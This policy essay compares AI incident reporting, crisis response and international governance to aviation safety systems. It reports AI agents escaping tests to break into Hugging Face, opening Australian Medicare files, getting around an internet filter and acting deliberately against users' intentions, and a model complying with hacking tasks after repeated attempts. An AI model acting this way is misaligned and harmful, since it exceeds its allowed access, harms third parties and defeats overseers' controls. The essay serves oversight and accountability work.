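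Disclosure also brought scrutiny from public officials. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, as IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports, and several state attorneys general showed an interest in investigating. In a letter published by Capitol Releases (2026), another senator asked whether OpenAI had withheld information from METR and Redwood. These are reasonable questions for elected officials to ask, but a company that is the first to discover its next near miss may decide that it is safer not to report it.

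Confidentiality seems to help. For a May 2026 report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and unpublished information, and METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's position was a little like NASA's, since it had no power to punish the companies. The US centre can't fine developers either, which makes it a plausible recipient for voluntary reports. But under the practices, the reports also go to the National Security Agency, and a foreign developer may not want to tell an American intelligence agency about its weaknesses.

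The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) would be hard to copy exactly for AI because only a handful of companies build frontier models. NASA, which runs ASRS, can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but a report about 700 agents attacking a website would point to a particular company even if it didn't name one. It might work better to protect individual employees who report, as ASRS does with pilots. Employees of AI companies don't hold a licence that a regulator could suspend, so they would need protection against dismissal and against lawsuits for breaking confidentiality agreements.

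### Whether protection would shield negligence

A company could abuse a promise of protection by reporting a problem and then doing nothing about it. ASRS limits this risk by excluding deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and repeat offenders. Under a similar AI scheme, a company could avoid a fine for a model's escape from a test if it reported the escape within ten days and fixed the cause. It would lose this protection if it concealed the escape or restarted the test without a fix.

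The law can also protect a report without protecting the conduct it describes. A court would not see what an engineer told the investigators, but it could still demand the company's logs and emails. Victims such as Hugging Face would keep their right to sue.

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems are meant both to help people learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because each aim calls for a different design. Fear of fines keeps people from reporting, while a system that never leads to penalties does little to hold companies accountable. They suggest that governments may need several systems, each with one aim. For AI, that could mean confidential reports of near misses to a body with no power to punish, mandatory reports of actual harm to a regulator, and a separate investigator for the worst cases.

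Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI have proposed a US investigator of AI incidents, modelled on the NTSB. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that the investigator could demand documents and testimony and hire outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open an inquiry only after a clearly defined event, limit the inquiry to that incident and keep some confidential information secret. It would also have priority over other agencies so that a company would not face several inquiries at once.

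The institutes that test models would be a poor place for this investigator. According to Kahn, one of the summer's most serious incidents happened while the UK institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos model. An institute can't credibly investigate an accident in its own test. Aviation keeps its investigators separate from its regulators for the same reason.

### Security and trade secrets

Details of a software flaw can help other attackers until it is repaired, so the people who can repair it should get the details at once, and the public can get them later. OpenAI did this with the first flaw, which it reported to the maker of the software service on 6 July. By late August it could publish a long technical account of the attack, so the need for secrecy had mostly been temporary.

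Trade secrets last longer. OpenAI removed some facts about how it had trained the research model and let METR quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, though METR could paraphrase the rest. This did little harm to the account of what happened, but the cause may lie in the training, and a full explanation would require the details that OpenAI wanted to keep from its competitors. Annex 13 offers a partial solution. Investigators and the other states' representatives can see sensitive evidence, but they publish only what readers need to understand the causes and the recommendations.

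Such an investigation would be harder across borders. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States. If the agents had broken into a French hospital, France would have wanted to lead the inquiry, but an American company would have held most of the evidence. Under Annex 13, a country must give the lead investigators any relevant information it holds. No such agreement exists for AI, and a government that sees a model's hacking ability as a military asset would be reluctant to sign one.

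### When one accident could be too many

Reporting and investigation can't replace safeguards that work the first time, because nobody could accept an AI accident that killed millions of people as a way to learn. They can still help if they begin with small events. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI had noticed several of the earlier warnings. A confidential reporting system might have let a worried employee tell someone outside the company in June, just as an ASRS report from the United crew might have warned TWA in 1974.

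A run of near misses is weak evidence of how bad the next event could be, so it is not reassuring that METR's 44 incidents all ended well. By the rule of three, 44 incidents without a catastrophe would still be compatible with a 1 in 15 chance that the next such incident becomes one. The real chance may be far lower, and the incidents were too varied for a proper estimate.

The evidence may also become harder to interpret. METR and Redwood could follow the attack because the agents reasoned and wrote to one another in ordinary language. Greenblatt has warned that future models might not. An investigator could then have complete logs and still not know why the agents acted as they did. That is a good reason to investigate minor escapes now, while people can still understand the transcripts. Investigators of AI incidents should be able to open an inquiry as soon as agents defeat a safeguard,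 even if the agents have harmed nobody.

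## Coordination in a crisis

Crisis coordination is the work that governments and companies do together while a danger continues. They have to warn everyone the danger could reach, decide who acts, stop the danger, and agree when to resume operations. They have to act before they understand the cause, which investigators can take months to explain. Aviation assigns most of these tasks in advance, while AI developers and governments have mostly improvised.

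### The American ground stop of November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026, radar data and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights over the United States. According to IBTimes UK's *What Caused the US FAA Ground Stop*, controllers noticed the problem at 3:36 p.m. Eastern time. The FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop, which keeps aircraft at their departure airports, at 3:54 and lifted it at 8:15.

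The decision took only 18 minutes partly because nobody had to work out who should make it. Hindustan Times' *Overloaded network that grounded US flights* explains that the FAA's national command centre issues ground stops after consulting other FAA facilities, and a ground stop overrides all other measures for managing traffic. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reports that the FAA told the public it had halted all flights and would handle international ones case by case. Canada offered help, including room for aircraft bound for the United States.

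Some radar and radio links kept working, which let the aircraft already in the air land safely. But the ground stop contributed to disruption that affected more than 1.5 million passengers and included over 18,000 cancellations in three days, according to Reuters figures cited in Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

The FAA restarted traffic long before it could explain the failure. Its head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a preliminary account on 1 December, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. He said a technician in Arkansas was installing a new router and didn't know that the fibre-optic line had a fault. The technician forced the installation through, and the router flooded the network with messages. The contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility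 between two types of router, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). The transportation secretary has asked for an independent investigation of L3Harris and an audit of the FAA's oversight of the company.

Traffic could resume without a full explanation because officials had found the faulty equipment and taken it offline. Business Standard's *FAA halts installation of Juniper routers after air traffic disruption* (2026) reports that the FAA then paused further installations and relied on routers that had been in place for 25 years. According to the business aviation association NBAA, every ground stop also has an update time, when the FAA must extend or cancel it. But the FAA both runs air traffic control and regulates aviation, so it judged its own repair, and the outside investigation came afterwards.

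Some stops are much narrower. In late November 2025, the FAA required software updates on many Airbus A320-family aircraft. WTOP News' *Thousands of U.S. flight delays, hundreds of cancellations, after Thanksgiving* (2025) reports that JetBlue cancelled about 170 flights in one day while it updated its fleet. It was clear from the start that an aircraft needed the new software before it could fly again.

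### The volcanic ash closure of 2010

On 14 April 2010, the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began sending ash towards Europe's busiest air routes. Ash can melt inside a jet engine and stop it. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines in an ash cloud near Java, and the crew restarted them only after a long glide.

The volcanic ash warnings worked well. Nine regional centres around the world forecast where ash will drift, and the one in London covers Iceland. But the forecasts did not define a safe concentration of ash. Engine manufacturers had not agreed on one, and ICAO's guidance was to avoid ash. Avoiding it was practical over the Pacific, where aircraft can usually fly around a cloud. In April 2010 the ash cloud covered much of northern Europe, and one country after another closed its airspace.

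Airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights over the following week, stranding millions of passengers. They ran test flights, reported no damage and pressed governments to reopen the airspace. But the Finnish air force found melted ash in the engines of fighter jets that had flown through the cloud. Both findings could be correct, because the amount of ash varied from place to place.

On 19 April, European transport ministers agreed to divide the airspace into zones according to the expected amount of ash. The next day the British regulator, after talks with manufacturers, allowed flights where the forecast was below 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air, with extra inspections. In May it allowed short flights in up to 4 milligrams if the manufacturer agreed. Regulators set the limit during the crisis, while airlines were losing hundreds of millions of dollars a day. It may well have been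 sound, but it would have been easier to trust if regulators had worked it out beforehand.

National authorities closed the airspace, and airlines cancelled the flights. ICAO did not close or reopen any airspace, but it supplied the guidance and later convened a task force of regulators, scientists and manufacturers to improve it.

Europe also created a crisis coordination cell, which brings together the European Commission, the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, regulators and airlines. When another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in May 2011, airlines cancelled about 900 of the 90,000 flights planned over three days. The wind and the heavier ash helped limit the disruption, but the authorities also now had thresholds, knew whom to call, and had practised for an eruption only weeks earlier.

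### A late warning to Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. That was more than two months after the agent opened the files and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out, depending on the date in August.

The first of the two delays came from poor detection, and a duty to report would not have shortened it, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. The second came after the discovery. A company may reasonably take a day or two to check that its agent was responsible, but it can send a provisional warning in the meantime. The Australian government could have used that time to close the weakness, preserve its logs and find out whether anyone else had used the same route.

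In aviation, international standards specify what a country should report about a known danger in its airspace, in what format and to whom, so the warning doesn't depend on an airline's judgement. Australia belongs to the Network, but the Network's published work is about measuring models and includes no procedure for urgent warnings between members. An American company that needs to warn a foreign government has to decide for itself whether to call the health ministry, the cybersecurity agency or the embassy.

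### The channel between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. They also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese government writes "AI". Neither announcement defines an incident, sets a deadline for a warning or names the office that would receive it.

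Little has become public since then. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said the channel was meant to let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected the dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release.

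Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump then announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when they would apply. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By early December there was no public report that either country had used the channel or that it was ready for use.

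The channel could still be valuable. Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test. China might take this for an attack by the US government and respond in kind. In a quick call, the American side could explain that the agents had escaped, list the internet addresses they were using and say whether they were still running. Chinese engineers could check the addresses against their own logs, so China would not have to take the whole account on trust.

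A government can only pass on what it knows. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI identified its own agents about a week after the break-in had ended, so a call between Washington and Beijing would have come too late to stop it. For a channel between governments to be useful in a crisis, companies must be required to report incidents quickly.

For a crisis channel to work, someone also has to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence ministers, and China declined. Because political tension is highest when a warning matters most, the two governments would do better to give the channel to technical staff who use it every month for minor incidents, so that a call doesn't become a diplomatic event.

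### Stops that the companies chose

In 2026, AI developers paused some of their own work several times. Most pauses affected reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward it for success. During this training, agents use tools and may try actions nobody intended.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, but its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
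| 31 August | Anthropic | External hacking tests and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
| Late September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it is confident in additional safeguards |

OpenAI's September pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Later that month OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

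These were real sacrifices, since both companies were competing for customers and investors. Their actions show that a developer can halt expensive work within days if its managers want to. But each company decided for itself what to stop and for how long, and its competitors had no duty to join in. If several developers use similar training methods, a fault that leads one to pause probably exists at the others too.

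Airlines also sometimes ground aircraft voluntarily, but aviation regulators can step in if they don't. This happened with the 737 MAX, when one authority after another closed its airspace to the aircraft. The June order that barred foreign users from two Anthropic models shows that the US government can restrict a model quickly. No government has publicly set out when it would order a developer to stop training a model.

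### Whether a model can be grounded

The hardest task to copy from aviation is stopping the danger itself. It depends mainly on who holds the model's weights.

A model that runs on its developer's own servers is the easiest kind to withdraw. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and within days the company began restoring the previous version. Users didn't have to install anything. Developers also sell their models through cloud companies, so a complete withdrawal needs those companies' help, but only a small number of companies have to act.

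Switching off can also be dangerous. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave them incomplete. During the ground stop, controllers kept aircraft on the ground but helped those already flying to land. An AI developer could likewise refuse new tasks at once and let harmless tasks already running reach a safe stopping point. It would have to immediately cut off any agent that was attacking someone. Hospitals and banks also need a fallback, such as an older model or staff who can do the work by hand.

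Withdrawal also doesn't undo what an agent has already done. If the agent has stolen passwords or left a program running on someone else's computer, the developer has to tell the victim, who must find and remove the program.

**A stolen copy of a model** runs on computers that the developer doesn't control. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove the copies but could not retrieve those already downloaded. The leaked model was fairly weak. A government that stole a much stronger one would probably keep it secret and run it in its own data centres.

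After a model is stolen, the developer can fix the vulnerability the thief used, and cloud companies can suspend the thief's accounts if they find the model on their machines. Switching off the developer's own version might make things worse, because defenders could be using it to find the flaws that the thief will use the stolen copy to look for. The most useful response may be to warn other governments quickly and give defenders more access to the model.

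A model with public weights can't be grounded, because copies remain on private computers whatever websites and governments do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a developer who releases a model openly permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve safeguards and withdraw the model. The model's own refusals remain, but they may be easy to get around. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused the UK institute's hacking tasks but complied after a few repeated attempts.

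The same tests suggest how long withdrawing a closed model could limit access to its abilities. Two recent open-weight models had about the same hacking ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If a developer withdrew a closed model because it was too good at hacking, an open model with similar ability might be freely available half a year later. AISI cautions that open models may not match the latest jumps in ability so soon. Its estimate also covers only hacking, so the gap could be quite different for biology.

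Cost would not hold attackers back for long either. A long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and a little over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

An open-weight model can be stopped only before its developer publishes the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI offered its Kimi K3 model as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly less capable at hacking than the newest frontier models. If the British and American institutes had found it more capable, they could have warned Moonshot and their own governments, but they had no power to delay the release. A developer that always waited a few weeks between offering a model as a service and publishing its weights would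 at least give testers time to raise an alarm. Once the weights are public, an emergency plan has to protect the likely targets, for example by repairing software and watching for attacks.

### Who checks that it is safe to resume

OpenAI said in September that it would resume the paused work only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The company set this condition and would also judge whether the condition was met. This is a weak arrangement even if the managers are honest, because every week of delay costs the company money and they may miss flaws in their own fixes. Outsiders can find such flaws, as METR and Redwood staff did in OpenAI's monitoring.

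Aviation doesn't always have an outside check before a restart either, as the ground stop showed. But the FAA could return to equipment with a 25-year record. An AI developer can return to an older model, but that helps only if it doesn't have the same fault. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was already on the market.

For a narrow fault, an AI developer could follow the example of the A320 order and specify the repair at the start. If agents escaped through one software service, training could resume once the company had replaced the service and outside testers had failed to get through the new one. A fault in the model's learned goals or behavior is more like the 737 MAX case, because nobody can specify the repair in advance. The developer should then show its evidence to someone with the authority to stop training from resuming.

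The US centre has the agreements and access to do some of this checking, but no power to keep a pause in force. A company could voluntarily promise not to resume until the centre had published its opinion. The company could easily break that promise, but customers and investors would see that it had. The promise should also include a review date, like the update time of a ground stop, so that the pause doesn't continue without a reason or end unnoticed.

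### Proposals for an AI emergency body

In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, called for international agreements on emergency preparedness. Under their proposal, national AI safety authorities would register models, report incidents, agree on warning signs that trigger action and prepare response plans. The statement focuses on coordination among governments and leaves most of the details open.

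*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme for developers instead. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, which pause related work too. They resume once they have analysed the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Public pressure, a contract between companies, a shared auditor or the law could hold developers to the pause. The scheme would fix the main weakness of the 2026 pauses, which applied to one company at a time. But rivals that agree to stop work together may break competition law, and a developer that expects a failed test to halt the whole industry has reason to test less thoroughly. A legal duty to run the tests would deal with both problems better than a contract.

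Neither proposal specifies who would receive an emergency warning. The nuclear sector has more experience with this than aviation. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, states adopted a convention that requires them to notify others of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The IAEA keeps a list of national contact points that can receive a warning at any hour, and it organises exercises. An AI version could start with the national cybersecurity centres, which already have staff on duty at night. Each frontier developer would also name a person with the authority to switch off a model.

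Severity levels would help these people decide how fast to react. The nuclear scale runs from 0 to 7, but it is better for describing an accident than for guiding the first hours of the response. Japan rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4, then at 5, and raised it to 7 only a month later. For AI, the level should depend more on what could happen next than on the harm so far. The national authority could handle an agent that has escaped into a test network and stopped. If agents are still active in another country's hospitals, the developer should call that country within the hour, even if nobody has been hurt.

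Exercises cost little and would reveal the gaps quickly. The Network's members, who have already worked together on tests, could rehearse an incident in which AI agents on American servers break into a French hospital's computer systems on a Saturday night, and time how long the hospital waits for a useful warning. Another exercise should involve an open-weight model, so that participants have to respond without being able to shut the model down. China's absence is a serious gap, though its channel with the United States could carry warnings to Beijing until a wider arrangement exists.

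An emergency body of this kind would need a small staff, a contact list and perhaps two exercises a year. Like ICAO, it would pass on information and bring people together, but leave governments and companies to stop dangerous models. That makes it much easier to agree on than an agency that can shut down models itself. It would soon improve warnings, but it could get a dangerous model stopped only where a member government had the legal power to order the developer to act.

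## Why states agree to common rules

Governments founded ICAO while they disagreed about who would profit from air travel. They agreed on safety rules and postponed that dispute. Supporters of an "ICAO for AI" hope to repeat this, which would require rival governments to want common safety rules.

### The bargain of 1944

In late 1944, delegates from more than 50 countries met at the Stevens Hotel in Chicago. The war had produced long-range aircraft, new airfields and radar, and governments feared that fragmented prewar agreements would hold back peacetime flying. Regroup Playbook recounts that the Americans argued for "freedom in the air". The United States led the world in aircraft production, so open competition suited it. The British wanted "order in the air", with an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares, because they feared American airlines would monopolise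 world traffic.

The conference did not settle this argument. Under Article 6 of the Chicago Convention, a scheduled airline needs permission from each country it flies to, and governments have mostly negotiated that permission in pairs. The United States and the United Kingdom made one such deal in Bermuda in 1946. The British let airlines largely decide how many flights to offer, and the Americans accepted that both governments would approve fares.

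The technical subcommittees in Chicago agreed on common standards for weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. Fiorello La Guardia, the mayor of New York and a US delegate, joked to reporters that "everybody is against bad weather".

Some of these rules need almost no enforcement, because nobody gains by breaking them once every country has adopted them. For example, aircraft heading east usually cruise at odd thousands of feet and those heading west at even thousands. If two neighbouring countries used opposite rules, aircraft could meet head-on at the border. It matters little which rule countries choose as long as they all choose the same one.

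Some safety rules cost money to follow, and an airline could save money by skipping inspections. But a crash is very expensive for the airline and the manufacturer. The airline loses an aircraft and many future customers, and under the 1999 Montreal Convention it owes proven damages of up to about $200,000 per passenger even if it did nothing wrong. The grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing around $20 billion. Safety rules also protect careful airlines from competitors that would undercut them by taking risks.

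### The exemption for military aircraft

Governments could agree to common aviation rules more easily because the rules left out air forces, so they did not have to let foreigners examine their military aircraft. Article 3 of the Chicago Convention limits the treaty to civil aircraft and exempts state aircraft, which include those in military, customs and police service. The exemption depends on how a country uses an aircraft, not on its design, so the US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft is exempt even though it is a modified Boeing 737 airliner.

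State aircraft still share the sky with airliners, so Article 3 obliges governments to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they make rules for their state aircraft. This has not always kept civil aircraft safe. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. ICAO's members responded the next year with an amendment that bans the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In January 2025 a US Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

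Trager and colleagues' proposal for certifying countries has a similar exemption for military AI, but civilian and military AI are harder to separate than civilian and military aircraft. A regulator can certify an airliner without learning anything about the sensors and torpedoes on a military plane such as the P-8, but a regulator that tests how well a commercial model can hack learns roughly what an army could do with the same model.

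An exemption based on use could still cover some cases. If a developer sold one model to both banks and an army, the regulator could test the banks' version and ignore what the army did with its copy. But a government could keep a dangerous model away from the regulator by ordering it for military use only. If a military agent spread across the public internet, it could harm a hospital as easily as a civilian agent could. An AI treaty would therefore need its own version of "due regard", such as a duty to keep military agents under control and to warn other countries when one escapes.

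The United States and China have so far done the opposite of what governments did in 1944. The most specific point reported from their leaders' meeting in Shenzhen concerns military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent, the US treasury secretary, summed it up by saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Both sides have good reason to want this, since neither would benefit from a war that a machine started. But each would find it very hard to check whether a person had really made the other's decision.

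### Whether AI safety can be kept apart from competition

Bessent said the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and would survive the race for AI supremacy. In the same interview, he said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The meeting still went ahead, so talks on safety can continue during a trade dispute, as they did in Chicago.

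However, governments can separate some AI safety rules from competition much more easily than others:

- A common format for incident reports or a shared method of scoring a test gives neither country much of an advantage. These rules are the closest to the weather codes of 1944.
- A duty to test every model before release costs time. It affects all developers equally only if every country enforces it, and a government may suspect its rival of cheating.
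- A limit on how fast companies develop more capable models decides who leads. It resembles the British plan to allocate routes and fares, which the Americans rejected.

Much of the debate in 2026 was about the pace of AI development. The Straits Times reports that when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to "pace the frontier", he also wanted measures to slow China's progress, and China objected. A government that expects safety talks to hold it back has little reason to join them. The Chicago precedent suggests that negotiators would get further if they discussed incident reports and test methods separately from pace. But if the main danger is that developers move too fast, such an agreement would leave out the most important rule, a limit on pace.

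### Who pays when an AI model causes harm

Airlines have a strong interest in safety partly because their own customers and crews are on board, whereas AI developers' mistakes often harm people who never bought anything from them. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test and opened files at Australia's Medicare, and neither victim had chosen to take part.

It may also be unclear which developer is responsible. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. The government treated it as AI-enabled because of its speed and nature, but investigators had not established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Air crash investigators almost always know whose aircraft it was, but those investigating an attack with an open-weight model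 may never learn which model the attackers used, and its developer may lose nothing.

Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and prevents a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected saving is $1 billion, ten times the cost. But if the developer would pay for only 5% of the damage, because victims couldn't prove it was at fault or because it would go bankrupt first, its own expected saving is $50 million. A company that looked only at its profits would not buy the safeguard. Insurance or strict liability could raise the developer's share, but no company could pay for the worst accidents that researchers fear.

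Developers do bear some of the losses. In 2026 OpenAI paused training and shelved a model, and customers may leave a company whose agents attack strangers. Such losses give developers a reason to avoid accidents that the public can trace to them, but they protect much less against rare catastrophes or harm that emerges slowly and has many causes.

### Whether AI products need common rules

An airline can't fly abroad unless foreign controllers understand its pilots and foreign airports can handle its aircraft. An AI developer in California, however, can serve a customer in Kenya over the internet without any AI treaty. One of the strongest reasons governments had for agreeing on aviation rules in 1944 therefore doesn't apply to AI.

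Businesses still want common rules. Regroup Playbook cites an International Chamber of Commerce report warning that differing national standards already make business more expensive. Companies that audit AI models also want a globally recognised benchmark to audit against. Common rules would let a developer prepare one set of evidence for many countries, much as a type certificate saves an aircraft manufacturer from starting again in each market.

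This demand is weaker than aviation's, because a developer faced with different national rules has more paperwork but can usually still sell its product. Companies also have this reason to want a common standard only when they must satisfy several sets of rules, such as those of the EU, California and South Korea. Since weak common rules would reduce the paperwork as well as strong ones would, companies may support international standards without wanting strict ones.

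AI agents may increase the need for common rules. If a French company's agent orders goods from a Japanese company's agent, both companies need to know whom the agents represent and who is liable for a mistake. Rules on identity and payment would help agents trade, but they would not make the underlying models safer.

### What governments and developers wanted in 2026

Almost two-thirds of leaders mentioned AI in their speeches at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Türkiye proposed a UN convention, Singapore proposed a framework convention, and Germany and Singapore proposed mandatory testing and incident reporting. Several groups of governments and companies then made agreements of their own.

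| Date in 2026 | Initiative | Who joined at the start | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | US, China, UK, France |
| 29 September | White House accord | President Trump and six American companies | Other governments |
| 9 November | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Six countries and ten companies | US, China, UK, Google, Meta |
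| 15 November | San Francisco Declaration on supply chains | US and nine partners | China, France |

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the broadest of these appeals. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they ask companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

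The first signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and represented five of the Network's ten members. More than 30 countries have since backed the call, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Its standard-setting role would also resemble ICAO's, but ICAO has no role comparable to convening states when a product becomes too powerful.

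France did not sign the Nordic call at its launch. Seven weeks later President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced a separate declaration. According to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and named the Nordic call among the efforts they were building on. Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain joined France.

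*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that signed. They promised outside testing and ways to shut their models down, but did not agree on common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. Bessent and the British and Japanese prime ministers took part in the discussions, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*, but their countries did not sign.

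UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly that the UK wanted to be an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards", as LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports. He plans to make this the main focus of the UK's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. He wants its leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27–28 November 2027.

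Burnham named four aims to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026: people should be able to control AI systems and intervene when something goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage risks, and the public should benefit. He cited a letter in which the UK institute said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he accepted the world could not wait until the 2027 summit to act. IBTimes UK expected the UK institute to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026.

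US President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He gave economic reasons, calling AI the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution, crediting it with extraordinary growth and saying he did not want to destroy its potential. He also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, so he was rejecting foreign control more than the existence of risk.

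Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, made a different objection at the UN Security Council. He said that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand", according to an essay in IPS Journal by a former chief of staff of the OECD. The history of aviation partly supports his objection. By 1944 engineers had four decades of experience with powered flight, and governments had already tried international rules under the Paris Convention of 1919. But the objection is much stronger against detailed limits than against incident reports and joint tests, which help people learn about the technology.

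Trump's domestic alternative is the White House accord, which the Associated Press reported he signed in September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An auditor could still find problems that the company missed. Foreign governments could ask to see the results, but the accord does not oblige companies to share them.

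**China.** President Xi Jinping presents China as a supporter of international cooperation. In July 2026 he told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", and offered to help developing countries. He later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

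Xi's offer would appeal to countries that can't afford American models, and it would also increase the use of Chinese technology. The offer fits poorly with some safety rules, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release. China has not explained how its support for human control would apply to such models.

Several AI industry leaders have asked for international rules. Amodei backed a "global standards body", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged the US government to lead work on shared standards for frontier models. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development.

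These requests are partly self-interested. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to competitors, so it benefits from a rule that makes everyone pause. Established companies can also afford expensive tests that would keep smaller ones out of the market. But a rule that serves a company's interests can still be a good one. Large airlines also benefit from safety rules that a careless newcomer would find expensive.

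### A United Nations agency

A UN agency would have nearly universal membership, so countries that build no frontier models would have a say in the rules. That matters because these countries will use AI and suffer from its failures. The agency could also help them train evaluators, as ICAO helps countries with weak aviation authorities.

The main obstacle to an international AI agency is American opposition. ICAO began without one great power, the Soviet Union, which did not attend the Chicago conference and joined only in 1970. ICAO could work without it because few Soviet aircraft flew to the West. An AI agency without the United States would have no authority over the government that oversees most frontier developers.

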